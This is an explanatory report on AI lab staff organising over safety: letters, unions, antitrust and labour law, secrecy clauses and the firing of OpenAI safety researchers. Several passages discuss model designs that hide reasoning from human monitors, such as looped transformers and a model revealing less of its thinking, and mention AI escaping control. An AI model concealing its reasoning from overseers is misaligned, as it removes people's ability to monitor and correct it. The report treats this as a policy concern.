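Staff at rival labs kept talking after the letter. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind met to discuss what to do. Many agreed that the labs were moving too fast, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Later that month, more than a thousand people from rival companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

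When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, one former colleague wrote approvingly that he had taken "the group chat public". Employees at OpenAI, Meta and Google also discussed his warning in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Some employees joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Six people told reporters that some workers were now pressing top executives to pause development.

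Private conversations over dinner can build more trust than a petition, because people can ask each other what they would really do and judge the answer. But the people who come are probably the most worried, so an organiser who meets ten like-minded employees of a rival lab could easily overestimate how many others there would join a strike.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is an attempt to make such contacts last. The Irish Times reports that it began as an informal side project. Its organisers want stronger safeguards and want to help staff act together to hold a company to its safety promises. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it on social media two days after Coxon's resignation. She encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage. The Irish Times does not identify the coalition's founders or say whether Mishkin was one.

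The coalition's known work so far is modest. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in November that it was helping interested employees and looking at ways to do more, possibly using the laws and tactics of the labour movement. He had spoken to organisers and was encouraging readers to join them, so his account is sympathetic. Neither he nor The Irish Times describes a demand the coalition has made of a company or a pledge its members have exchanged.

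A lasting organisation could still do things that a one-off letter cannot, such as verifying members at several companies, keeping conditional pledges confidential and checking whether each company had kept its promises. Some researchers may already have enough influence for their promises to matter. According to Curi, they complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the February dispute, and top scientists could also obstruct any deal between the companies. If OpenAI's staff knew that Anthropic's researchers would block a concession, they would have more reason to hold out too.

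### Why executives fear antitrust law

The week Coxon resigned, Altman told an employee meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow development alongside rival labs. But two people with knowledge of the matter told the Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed on a slowdown among themselves.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay better models would deprive customers of improvements that competition would have given them, so a court could see it as a restriction on output. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, which carry prison terms of up to ten years, but they usually do so only for conduct such as price-fixing. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

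Safety would not be a reliable defense to an antitrust claim. An engineers' society forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act does not let competitors justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The labs would face less legal risk with a common testing standard that left each free to compete once its models had passed.

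In 1969 the Justice Department sued carmakers, accusing them of agreeing to delay equipment that would reduce pollution, and they settled. The case is another awkward precedent for labs that agree to slow down. The labs' purpose would be the opposite, to delay a technology because it might be dangerous, but their executives would have to persuade a court of that.

Each company may legally slow down on its own, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait. Matching decisions do not amount to an agreement if the companies make them independently. OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) quotes Altman telling CNBC in February that other companies "independently agree with" OpenAI's red lines, which was a legally safe thing to say. If the leaders of Google and OpenAI had formally agreed to "stand together", as the letter asked, they would have been rivals jointly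 refusing the terms of a customer, the government, that also enforces antitrust law.

Even proposing an agreement to a rival can create antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, with using an earnings call to invite its main rival to end a price war. But competitors can jointly ask the government for a law that restricts them all, because courts generally protect such requests as political activity. *Pacing the Frontier* therefore carried little antitrust risk, even with chief scientists among its signers.

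### Could unions make the pact instead?

Alexander argues that employees could make these agreements more safely than companies could, because negotiations between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny. He imagines OpenAI telling its researchers to build a "looped transformer", a design that would make a model's reasoning harder for people to monitor. In this scenario, Altman says that Anthropic will build one first if OpenAI does not. OpenAI's organisers phone their counterparts at Anthropic, who promise to strike if Anthropic tries, so neither company has to worry about the other racing ahead.

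In the earlier example, if the threat of a strike lowered a company's payoff for breaking ranks from 4 to 2, the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance problem again, and promises would be worth making. Employees also see what their own company is building, so they could detect cheating more easily than an outside inspector.

US law gives workers an exemption from antitrust law. The Clayton Act of 1914 states that human labour "is not a commodity", and the Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932 limited the power of federal courts to stop strikes. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court read the two laws together and held that strikes and boycotts are exempt if the union acts in its own interest and does not combine with "non-labor groups", most obviously employers.

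The Court enforced that limit in *Allen Bradley Co. v. Local Union No. 3* (1945). A New York electricians' union had arranged with local manufacturers and contractors to shut out equipment made elsewhere. The union could have sought this on its own, but it lost its exemption by joining with businesses to control the market. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Court held that a union may independently seek the same wages from every employer, but loses its exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose those wages on other employers.

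These rulings suggest that the employees' safest course is to act without their managers. If staff at each lab separately decided to refuse to build looped transformers, and told each other so, they would have a reasonable claim to the exemption. That claim would be much weaker if Altman had asked them to phone Anthropic, or if OpenAI had promised its staff that it would hold back if they stopped its rival. Alexander acknowledges that his example might "straddle the border of legality", depending partly on whether it looked like a "nod-and-wink deal" between Altman and Amodei.

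This weakens one of his main arguments. He recommends the pacts to employees who trust their managers, because staff could make deals when "executives' hands are tied". But the more a pact serves the executives' wishes, the more it looks like an agreement between the companies, made through their staff. Senior researchers raise the same problem, because a court might treat a chief scientist who joined the pact as part of management.

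The pact's subject also matters, because the exemption exists to protect workers' interests in their pay and conditions, and a model's design is ordinarily a business decision. Alexander suggests staff could argue that a design meant to automate research threatens their jobs. They would find it harder to connect a pact about surveillance or weapons to their employment. Alexander notes that legally recognised unions get broader antitrust protection but face closer scrutiny over whether they stick to workplace matters. He does not expect staff at AI companies to seek recognition, although DeepMind's London staff have done so under British law.

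Alexander would welcome legally borderline cases anyway. He thinks the publicity would help, any penalties would probably be weak, and the courts might take longer to rule than the labs take to build artificial general intelligence. This gamble is reasonable only for someone who shares his timeline. Companies might also avoid such a pact for fear of a lawsuit, even one they would eventually win.

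Confidentiality is a more immediate obstacle. OpenAI's organisers could hardly ask Anthropic's staff to make a promise about an unreleased design without revealing that OpenAI was considering it. OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it dismissed in October of leaking information about its looped-transformer experiments. Alexander believes the accusations were false, but the dismissals were still a warning to anyone thinking of discussing such work with a rival's employees. Organisers could avoid naming a project by agreeing in advance on a general rule, such as refusing to build any model whose reasoning people cannot inspect.

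Such a pact would also leave out other developers. Alexander concedes that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the design, but he hopes an agreement between two leading labs would give the industry and governments a standard to follow. Deccan Herald's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* contrasts the United States with much of Western Europe, where unions can bargain for a whole sector. A sector-wide agreement would bind a company's domestic rivals to the same terms, so its staff would not have to guess what the others would do. American employers may bargain jointly with a union, but the law does not require them to.

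## Unions and the legal right to act together

Staff at Google DeepMind's London office want Google to negotiate with them through a union, which would be the first at a frontier lab (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). They mainly object to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Labour law in Britain and the United States grew out of disputes over pay, hours and working conditions, so it protects people who organise but gives them much less help when they want to change what a company builds or whom it sells to.

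### The drive at Google DeepMind

The campaign began after Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED. Employees joined a branch of the CWU for technology workers, and its members at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, in which an employer agrees to bargain with a union that represents a group of staff. CWU dates the vote to May 2026, but Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* dates it to April, when staff had heard that Google was close to a deal with the Pentagon. The union did not publish the number of voters, so it is unclear how many DeepMind employees supported recognition.

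In early May John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for tech workers, asked the head of Google UK to recognise the CWU and Unite, one of Britain's largest unions. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the staff wanted Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI, restore the old pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. A software developer told The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) that management had ignored two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures, and had given "non-answers" to questions at staff meetings.

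Google declined to recognise the unions on 19 May but offered to talk through Acas, Britain's publicly funded conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that the offer gave the two sides 20 working days, or longer if they agreed, before the unions could turn to the Central Arbitration Committee. The talks failed, and Chadfield said Google had handed them to its human resources and labour relations staff, who treated them as a "box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind spokesperson Tom Hewett replied that the company had acted in good faith and listened to employees both for and against a union. The unions applied to the committee on 12 November.

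The same two unions had already tried to organise Google's wider British workforce. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* lists the 2023 layoffs, pay and grievance procedures among the reasons, all ordinary union concerns. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records an application for recognition at Google UK. The application evidently did not succeed, because Google told Nolan six months later that it had no recognised union in Britain.

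### How a union wins recognition in Britain

Parliament created a procedure that lets a union compel an unwilling employer to recognise it. The Employment Rights Act 2025 made several of its steps easier from April 2026.

| Step | What the rules require | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The union writes to the employer, which has 10 working days to respond | Early May |
| Talks | If the employer offers to negotiate, both sides have 20 working days, or longer by agreement | Failed |
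| Application | The union shows the committee that at least 10% of the proposed group are members | 12 November |
| Bargaining unit | The two sides agree which jobs the union would represent, or the committee decides | Unions propose about 1,000 staff |
| Ballot | More people vote for recognition than against it | Staff expect one within months |
| Method | The two sides agree how to negotiate, or the committee imposes a method | Only if the unions win |

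Before April, a union also had to persuade the committee that most of the workers concerned would probably favour recognition. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asked employees to sign for that purpose. The unions at DeepMind now need only 10% membership, or about 100 members in a unit of 1,000, and ministers can lower the threshold to as little as 2%. If more than half the unit already belong to the union, the committee can grant recognition without a ballot, though it may still hold one.

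The old ballot rules were also stricter. A union needed a majority of the votes and the support of at least 40% of the whole unit, which at DeepMind would have meant 400 votes in favour. Now a majority of the votes is enough, so the union could win by 151 to 149. Two union supporters told Steinhorn they hoped more than half the office would vote. The law doesn't require that turnout, but a narrow win among a few hundred voters would give Google an easy reason to doubt that the union spoke for the staff.

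Published figures for the size of the unit differ. WIRED, whose reporters saw the application, gives roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, and CWU gives more than 1,000. Steinhorn gives 1,200 but uses the same number for the whole London office, so she may be counting people the unions left out. The application is better evidence of who would vote, though the committee could choose a different group if Google challenges it.

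The committee may not have ordered a ballot yet. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that employees would vote "soon", but gave no date and did not mention a decision by the committee. In November the organisers told colleagues only that they expected a vote in the coming months.

Another CWU case shows how long this can take. The union applied in May 2025 to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge, and the Central Arbitration Committee accepted the application three weeks later (*Acceptance Decision*, 2025). The committee ruled on the bargaining unit in August and was still dealing with complaints of unfair practices the following May. On 1 June 2026, it declared that the union was not entitled to recognition (*Recognition Decision*, 2026). The new rules remove some grounds for argument, but Google can still dispute which jobs belong in the unit.

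If the unions lost a recognition ballot at DeepMind, they generally could not apply again for the same workers for three years. They could lose. In November 2026 the British staff of Rockstar Games, which makes the Grand Theft Auto series, voted against recognition by 75.3% to 24.7%, on a turnout of 93.2% (Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026)). The result is a poor forecast of DeepMind's because Rockstar's staff were not voting about military contracts, but it shows that a busy and visible union can have the support of only about a quarter of voters.

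Since 30 October, unions have had a right to seek access to workplaces, which gives them another way to reach undecided staff. Kelly (2026), in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*, reports that another union, Prospect, has agreed terms with Google. The deal covers about 7,000 employees but not DeepMind, where the two sides are expected to make a separate arrangement, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*.

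### What Google would have to discuss

If the unions win, the law will require Google to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. If the two sides cannot agree on how to bargain, the committee can impose a method that a court will enforce, usually a timetable of meetings at which the union makes a claim and the employer answers it. The employer has to take part but does not have to agree to anything.

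Google has relied on these limits from the start. In May it said the request it had refused was to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News. Steinhorn's sources say that management now argues that a union could negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts or technologies people work on. This is a fair account of what the law can compel, except that it leaves out basic pay. A union could therefore win the ballot, and Google could still lawfully refuse to discuss any of the four demands that started the campaign.

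But an employer can agree to discuss more. At Rockstar, a vote for recognition would have given staff a right to be consulted on layoffs and the introduction of AI. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that a union might win a place in the company's ethics or deployment reviews, or even on Alphabet's board. Google would have to agree to that voluntarily, perhaps to avoid a strike or a wave of resignations, so the outcome would depend more on how hard the researchers are to replace than on the ballot.

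The right to refuse work on moral grounds fits labour law best of the four demands because it concerns the employee's own duties. In the English case *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from showing the FA Cup final in South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a dispute about employment, but Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. Later judges were more cautious. In *Universe Tankships* (1982), Lord Cross warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment by insisting that the employer write the demand into its contracts. A moral refusal clause at DeepMind might pass that test, since it would settle what each person had to do. But it would achieve less than the other demands, because Google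 could give the work to somebody with no objection.

A British union can call a strike without being recognised by the employer, but the law shields the union from being sued, and the strikers from dismissal, only if the dispute is "wholly or mainly" about matters such as terms of employment, duties or dismissals. In *Mercury Communications v Scott-Garner* (1983), telephone engineers had refused to connect Mercury, a new private competitor, to British Telecom's network. They said they feared for their jobs, but the Court of Appeal thought they were probably fighting the government's policy of ending the monopoly. That precedent would count against DeepMind staff who struck to make Google leave Project Nimbus. They would have a stronger case if they struck because Google had disciplined someone for refusing to work on the project.

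### What US law protects

American employees can act together without a union. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects "concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection". In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), seven non-union workers walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop, and the Supreme Court held that the company could not fire them for it. Two OpenAI researchers who together asked for better whistleblower protection would be relying on the same right.

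The Act excludes supervisors, whom it defines as people who use their own judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or whose recommendations on these matters count. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who shape company policy. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), it put Yeshiva's professors in this category because they effectively decided what the university taught and whom it admitted. The Act therefore protects an engineer who runs experiments that others have planned. It probably does not protect a team leader who assigns work to colleagues, and it almost certainly does not protect a chief scientist who helps decide which models to train. Directing AI agents would not make someone a supervisor, since a supervisor has to direct employees.

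These exclusions weaken the legal position of the people with the most leverage. A company can lawfully dismiss a senior researcher for leading a protest that it would have to tolerate from her junior colleagues.

Legal protection also depends on the subject of the protest. The Supreme Court held in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) that employees may pursue their interests through politics as well as at work, but that the Act does not protect activity whose connection to those interests is too weak. In a 2004 case about a nursing home in Orchard Park, New York, employees had reported excessive heat to a state hotline. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, held that they were not protected because they had acted for the residents and not for themselves. Lab employees who warn that a model could help a terrorist would face the same objection.

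Scott Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that many safety issues are also workplace issues, such as whistleblower protection, auditing and the staffing of safety teams. Staffing is both because an understaffed team has more work and is less likely to do it well. He concedes that employees could not get around the rule by arguing that the end of the world would worsen their working conditions, because a disaster has to harm those conditions more than it harms everything else.

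Employees who strike risk more than those who sign a petition. Under a rule that dates from *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), an employer may not fire people for a lawful strike over pay or conditions but may permanently replace them. Alexander describes permanent replacement as a way to fire strikers after the strike, but replaced strikers keep a right to return when a suitable job becomes vacant. Employees who strike for a political aim that their employer cannot grant are not protected from being fired.

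An organised group can also break the law. In 1980 American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. The Supreme Court ruled in *International Longshoremen's Association v. Allied International* (1982) that this was an illegal boycott because it hurt businesses that were not involved in the dispute. A US union that struck to make Google drop a government customer might face a similar claim.

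### Three safety demands

Alexander wants staff to make the companies keep the promises they made in September, for example by insisting that they hire, by a fixed date, independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Staff who asked for this together would be safest if they linked it to their own position, perhaps by demanding that no one be punished for speaking to an evaluator. Choosing the evaluator and deciding what that person may examine look much more like business decisions. A company would have to bargain with a recognised union over rules for disciplining staff who talked to the evaluator, but probably not over the appointment.

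Refusing to build a less monitorable model, such as the looped transformer that Alexander discusses, is harder to protect. Researchers could argue in a joint letter that they cannot do their jobs properly if nobody can inspect the model's reasoning, and that letter may well be lawful concerted activity. But declining to work on the design while continuing their other work is a partial strike, which US law does not protect because employees may not choose among their assigned tasks while being paid. A full walkout would be legally safer, provided that its aim concerned their work. Another federal law protects people who stop work because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their workplace, but researchers could hardly rely on it, because a model that might escape human control does not endanger its developers more than anyone else.

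A pause in training is even less like a working condition, because what to make and when are among the most basic decisions of any business. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer did not have to bargain over closing part of its operation for economic reasons, though it did have to bargain over the effects on staff. Alexander gets around this by pointing to the threat that automation poses to researchers' jobs. A strike for limits on replacing workers, or for retraining and severance pay, would be quite conventional.

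That argument applies better to the job losses than to the pause. The company could reply that a long pause would also leave researchers without work. Lawyers would read the strikers' messages, and if most of them were about human extinction, the board might conclude that job security was a pretext. If the staff wanted the US government to negotiate a worldwide pause, they would be striking over something their employer could not deliver.

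### Alexander's informal organisations

Alexander concludes that staff at American labs should not bother with official recognition for a union. Two employees could put up a sign saying "OpenAI Safety Union", or call themselves a research council if "union" sounded too hostile. The company could not then legally fire people for joining, talking to other members or planning demands together. The group could challenge unfair dismissals and press the company to disclose how it divides its computing power.

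*Washington Aluminum* supports the basic point that a group needs no official status to act together. Google provides a precedent, since the Alphabet Workers Union has recruited there since 2021 without general recognition. The union's clearest legal successes have been on conventional labor issues. CWA's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable* describes a ruling that contractors had the right to bargain with Google, and reports that workers on the Google Help team won a contract in December 2024.

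But he overstates the protection. He does not mention that the Act excludes supervisors and managers, or that a partial strike is unprotected whatever its purpose. He also overlooks a legal risk in suggesting that well-meaning executives should welcome such groups. The Act forbids employers to dominate or financially support a labour organisation, a rule Congress adopted to stop companies from setting up unions they controlled. If OpenAI founded and paid for an "OpenAI Research Council" that negotiated over working conditions, that could be illegal.

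Alexander would probably not be troubled by most of this, since he expects the researchers' scarcity to protect them better than the law does. The weak legal remedies support his view. An employee who proves she was fired illegally can usually get her job back, along with her lost earnings minus whatever she earned elsewhere in the meantime. That may be very little for a researcher whom a rival hires within two weeks. So the law would matter most to staff who are easier to replace, and a group that wanted more than a dozen members would need those staff.

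Some employees see no need to organise. A DeepMind union supporter told Steinhorn that Anthropic's staff were more "Dario-pilled" than others, meaning they trusted Dario Amodei too readily, although some were interested in organising over corporate governance. Alexander counters that a loyal workforce could make its managers' promises more believable. The same DeepMind employee thought Americans cared more about the danger to humanity than military contracts. An organisation would have to choose between these causes or hold together people who disagreed about them. Few of its recruits would have union experience, since only 3.7% of American workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10% of all workers.

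Companies usually object that a union would come between them and their staff. After the ballot at Rockstar, an executive praised the company's "direct relationships" with its employees. Early in the DeepMind campaign, management instead claimed that unions were undemocratic, according to Steinhorn's sources. That objection is weak against a union that is asking for a ballot of everyone concerned. It would be much stronger against two employees protesting with a sign, who could claim to speak for their colleagues without ever asking them. An informal group could answer it by publishing its membership and letting members vote on its demands, though this would show managers how small it was.

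### Has there been a research strike?

Staff on a research strike would stop improving Gemini but carry on with other work. They would need to agree on which tasks count as improving it, since the same engineer might fix a fault and test a better training method on the same day. They would also have to decide whether to exempt safety research, which many of them would not want to interrupt but which can also make a model more useful.

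In Britain, lab employees could do this lawfully if the dispute qualified. Ballots usually ask separately about strikes and "action short of a strike", such as refusing overtime or particular duties. In a November vote at the BBC, 79% of the journalists who took part in Great Britain and abroad backed a strike and 91% backed lesser action, according to Media News' *Dziennikarze BBC poparli strajk w sporze o przymusowe zwolnienia* (2026), a Polish report. Since February, a union has had to give the employer 10 days' notice of action, and a successful ballot is valid for 12 months.

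The notice rules out a lawful secret strike of the kind some DeepMind staff have considered. Participants who stayed at work could still lose their pay. In *Wiluszynski v Tower Hamlets* (1989), a council had warned staff that it would not pay them if they refused to answer councillors' enquiries. They refused but did the rest of their work, and the Court of Appeal held that the council owed them nothing for that period. In the United States, a research strike would be a partial strike, so Google could discipline American colleagues who joined in.

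No research strike at a frontier lab is publicly known. Computer Weekly wrote that staff campaigning against military contracts were only considering research strikes, although Nolan's report in May listed them as part of the campaign, which could suggest that one was under way. The developer who spoke to The National said that employees "would discuss" one if negotiations failed. Sofia Liguori told Steinhorn in December that employees were not close to a strike, though she thought the company could not withstand one. A few people may have held back their best ideas without telling anyone. The nearest known precedent is the Group of Nine's refusal at Google in 2018.

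## Retaliation, secrecy agreements and whistleblower protection

Staff who object to what a lab is building often know things the company may lawfully keep secret. Workers who want higher pay can explain their complaint to anyone, but researchers who fear a new model design can hardly do so without describing it. If the company dismisses them, the two sides can dispute whether it was protecting its secrets or silencing its critics.

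### What an employee risks by speaking

Nearly all lab employees sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, and it still binds them after they leave. Companies have good reason to require one, since a rival could save months of work by copying a leaked training method. A non-disparagement clause goes much further and forbids current or former employees to criticise the company. An engineer bound only by confidentiality can call her employer reckless as long as she reveals no secrets, but under a non-disparagement clause the company could sue her for saying so, even if she used only public information.

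A private company can also punish its critics through their equity. Former employees can usually sell their shares only in sales that the company arranges, and it can exclude them. A dismissed employee loses her unvested shares, and most US employers can fire someone for no reason, though not for a reason the law forbids. Google's firing of the Nimbus protesters showed that a large lab will use this power against a group.

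These risks change the earlier example, in which success was worth $50,000 to an employee and signing had an expected cost of $5,000. If she also had $2 million of vested equity and saw a 5% chance of losing it by signing, her expected cost would rise to $105,000. She would then do better to stay silent even if her signature were certain to bring success.

### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that former OpenAI employees rarely criticised the company because it had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose vested equity.

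Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left OpenAI in April after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he said he had given up his equity so that he could remain free to criticise the company. The New York Times later valued the equity at about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

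The ban on mentioning the agreement made joint action especially difficult. People who had signed could not tell one another, so each departing employee had to decide whether to sign without knowing how many others objected. The first person to speak about the agreement had to be someone who had refused to sign it.

Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or exclude them from share sales. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the promise was mutual.

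OpenAI gave way quickly because it was giving up a power that, by its own account, it had never used, and keeping that power would have alarmed researchers it hoped to hire. No group of employees had threatened anything, so this was mostly a success for one former employee and a reporter. But it made joint action safer, because former staff could now sign a letter without risking their savings.

Some of Anthropic's severance agreements also contained non-disparagement clauses. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. That October, Anthropic wrote into its safety policy that such clauses would not prevent anyone from raising safety concerns or from revealing that the clauses existed.

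In a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, anonymous whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements with current staff required them to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. In July, five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked Altman about the agreements, Whistleblower Network News reported.

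### The "right to warn" letter

Eleven of the 13 people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024, were current or former OpenAI employees. The only signatory who had worked at Anthropic was Neel Nanda, who was by then at DeepMind, so Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Internal Revolt Over Safety and Transparency* names only OpenAI and DeepMind. Nanda was the only current lab employee to sign by name. All four current OpenAI employees and two former ones signed anonymously. The prominent computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

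In the text that VentureBeat reprinted, the signers mainly argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but governments had not yet regulated many of the risks that worried the signers. They said confidentiality agreements prevented staff from raising those risks with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. The signers asked AI companies to accept four principles.

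| Principle | Closest equivalent by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Do not ban criticism over risk, or punish it by withholding vested equity | OpenAI's 2024 release; Anthropic's 2024 policy |
| Give staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation | An anonymous internal channel, which SB 53 requires of the largest developers |
| Let staff raise risks with the public as well, provided they protect trade secrets | No general legal right in the United States |
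| Do not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | Limited protection in EU and UK law |

The fourth principle caused the most disagreement. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected publicly that it relied too heavily on individuals' judgement about when to release confidential information, and that it would damage trust between safety staff and their colleagues. The damage to trust is a real risk, because engineers who expect safety researchers to publish what they learn may stop sharing information with them. The signers answered that staff would publish only after other channels had failed, so a company could avoid disclosure by building a channel that worked. But the principle does not specify who decides whether a channel has failed, and an employee may sincerely believe it has failed when the company has investigated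 and rejected their complaint.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Altman was a member of that committee until September 2024, so a complaint about him could have come before it while he was a member. Google declined to comment to The New York Times.

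### The lifelong clause at Google DeepMind

In 2026, Sofia Liguori made public a lifelong non-disparagement clause in DeepMind's employment contract. Staff agreed to it when they joined, whereas OpenAI had presented its version to departing employees, whose equity was at stake. Liguori told Steinhorn that she had looked into other frontier labs' terms and found none as restrictive.

The amendment DeepMind is considering would retroactively release people who have already signed. Steinhorn gives no date and quotes no commitment from Google, so the clause may still bind former staff.

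English law already limits the clause. The Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term that prevents a worker from making a "protected disclosure", such as reporting a crime or a danger to someone's health or safety. Liguori's warnings about weapons that kill without proper human oversight might qualify, but a former colleague's remark that Google had become greedy would not. Petitions and recruiting conversations depend on ordinary criticism of that kind, and the clause could deter it even if Google never sued anyone.

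### Telling retaliation from discipline

A company may dismiss an employee for leaking trade secrets even if she has criticized it. It retaliates if it uses a minor breach as an excuse to dismiss her for speaking out. A company can have both motives, so the useful test is whether it would have dismissed her if she had kept quiet about safety.

How the company treated other staff is usually the best evidence of whether a dismissal was retaliation. If colleagues shared similar documents with outsiders and received only a warning, the dismissal looks like punishment for something else. Investigators would also want to know whether the company had written the rule down before the employee broke it, what she disclosed, and what managers wrote to each other when they decided to dismiss her. A company that gives different reasons at different times is harder to believe. Timing is weaker evidence,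 because a safety researcher who argues with managers all year will have raised some concern shortly before any dismissal.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with outside researchers months earlier. He also said the company told him that he was fired rather than warned because he had sent the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, led to his departure, and no court has heard the evidence.

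### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had parted ways with Jasmine Wang, a program manager on its safety team, and the researchers Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Balesni and Korbak had led an influential paper arguing that AI companies should preserve the chain of thought, the written reasoning that lets people monitor a model. Both had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, to examine the incident, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact.

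*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a later Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes what happened before the dismissals. Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should not build models whose reasoning people could no longer read. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI and wrote a similar one. He says he discussed his version with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

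On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies having given The Information anything confidential.

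| Disputed point | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| What they mishandled | Unspecified sensitive information, over repeated violations | They shared nothing confidential outside the company, and nobody explained the charge in writing |
| Contact with outsiders | Signal was not an approved channel | Korbak says talking to METR was his job; Balesni says OpenAI had authorised his talks with Greenblatt |
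| Disappearing messages | One reason among several | Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The company did not object to the access itself | She had asked for its removal, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |
| The underlying reason | A breach of trust, unrelated to safety concerns | Their safety advocacy and work with outside organisations |

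On 8 October, the researchers published a four-page letter to members of OpenAI's board and its safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion between its researchers and outside ones. They also asked for clear written rules for working with outsiders, but did not ask for their jobs back. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their claim that they had "acted in line with OpenAI's mission and within the working norms of the time".

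OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. Its research leaders wrote in a statement on 9 October that the investigation had found a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter", that they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that they preferred to keep employment matters private (reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Balesni invited the company to write to the three directly with any specific concerns and predicted that it would not, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

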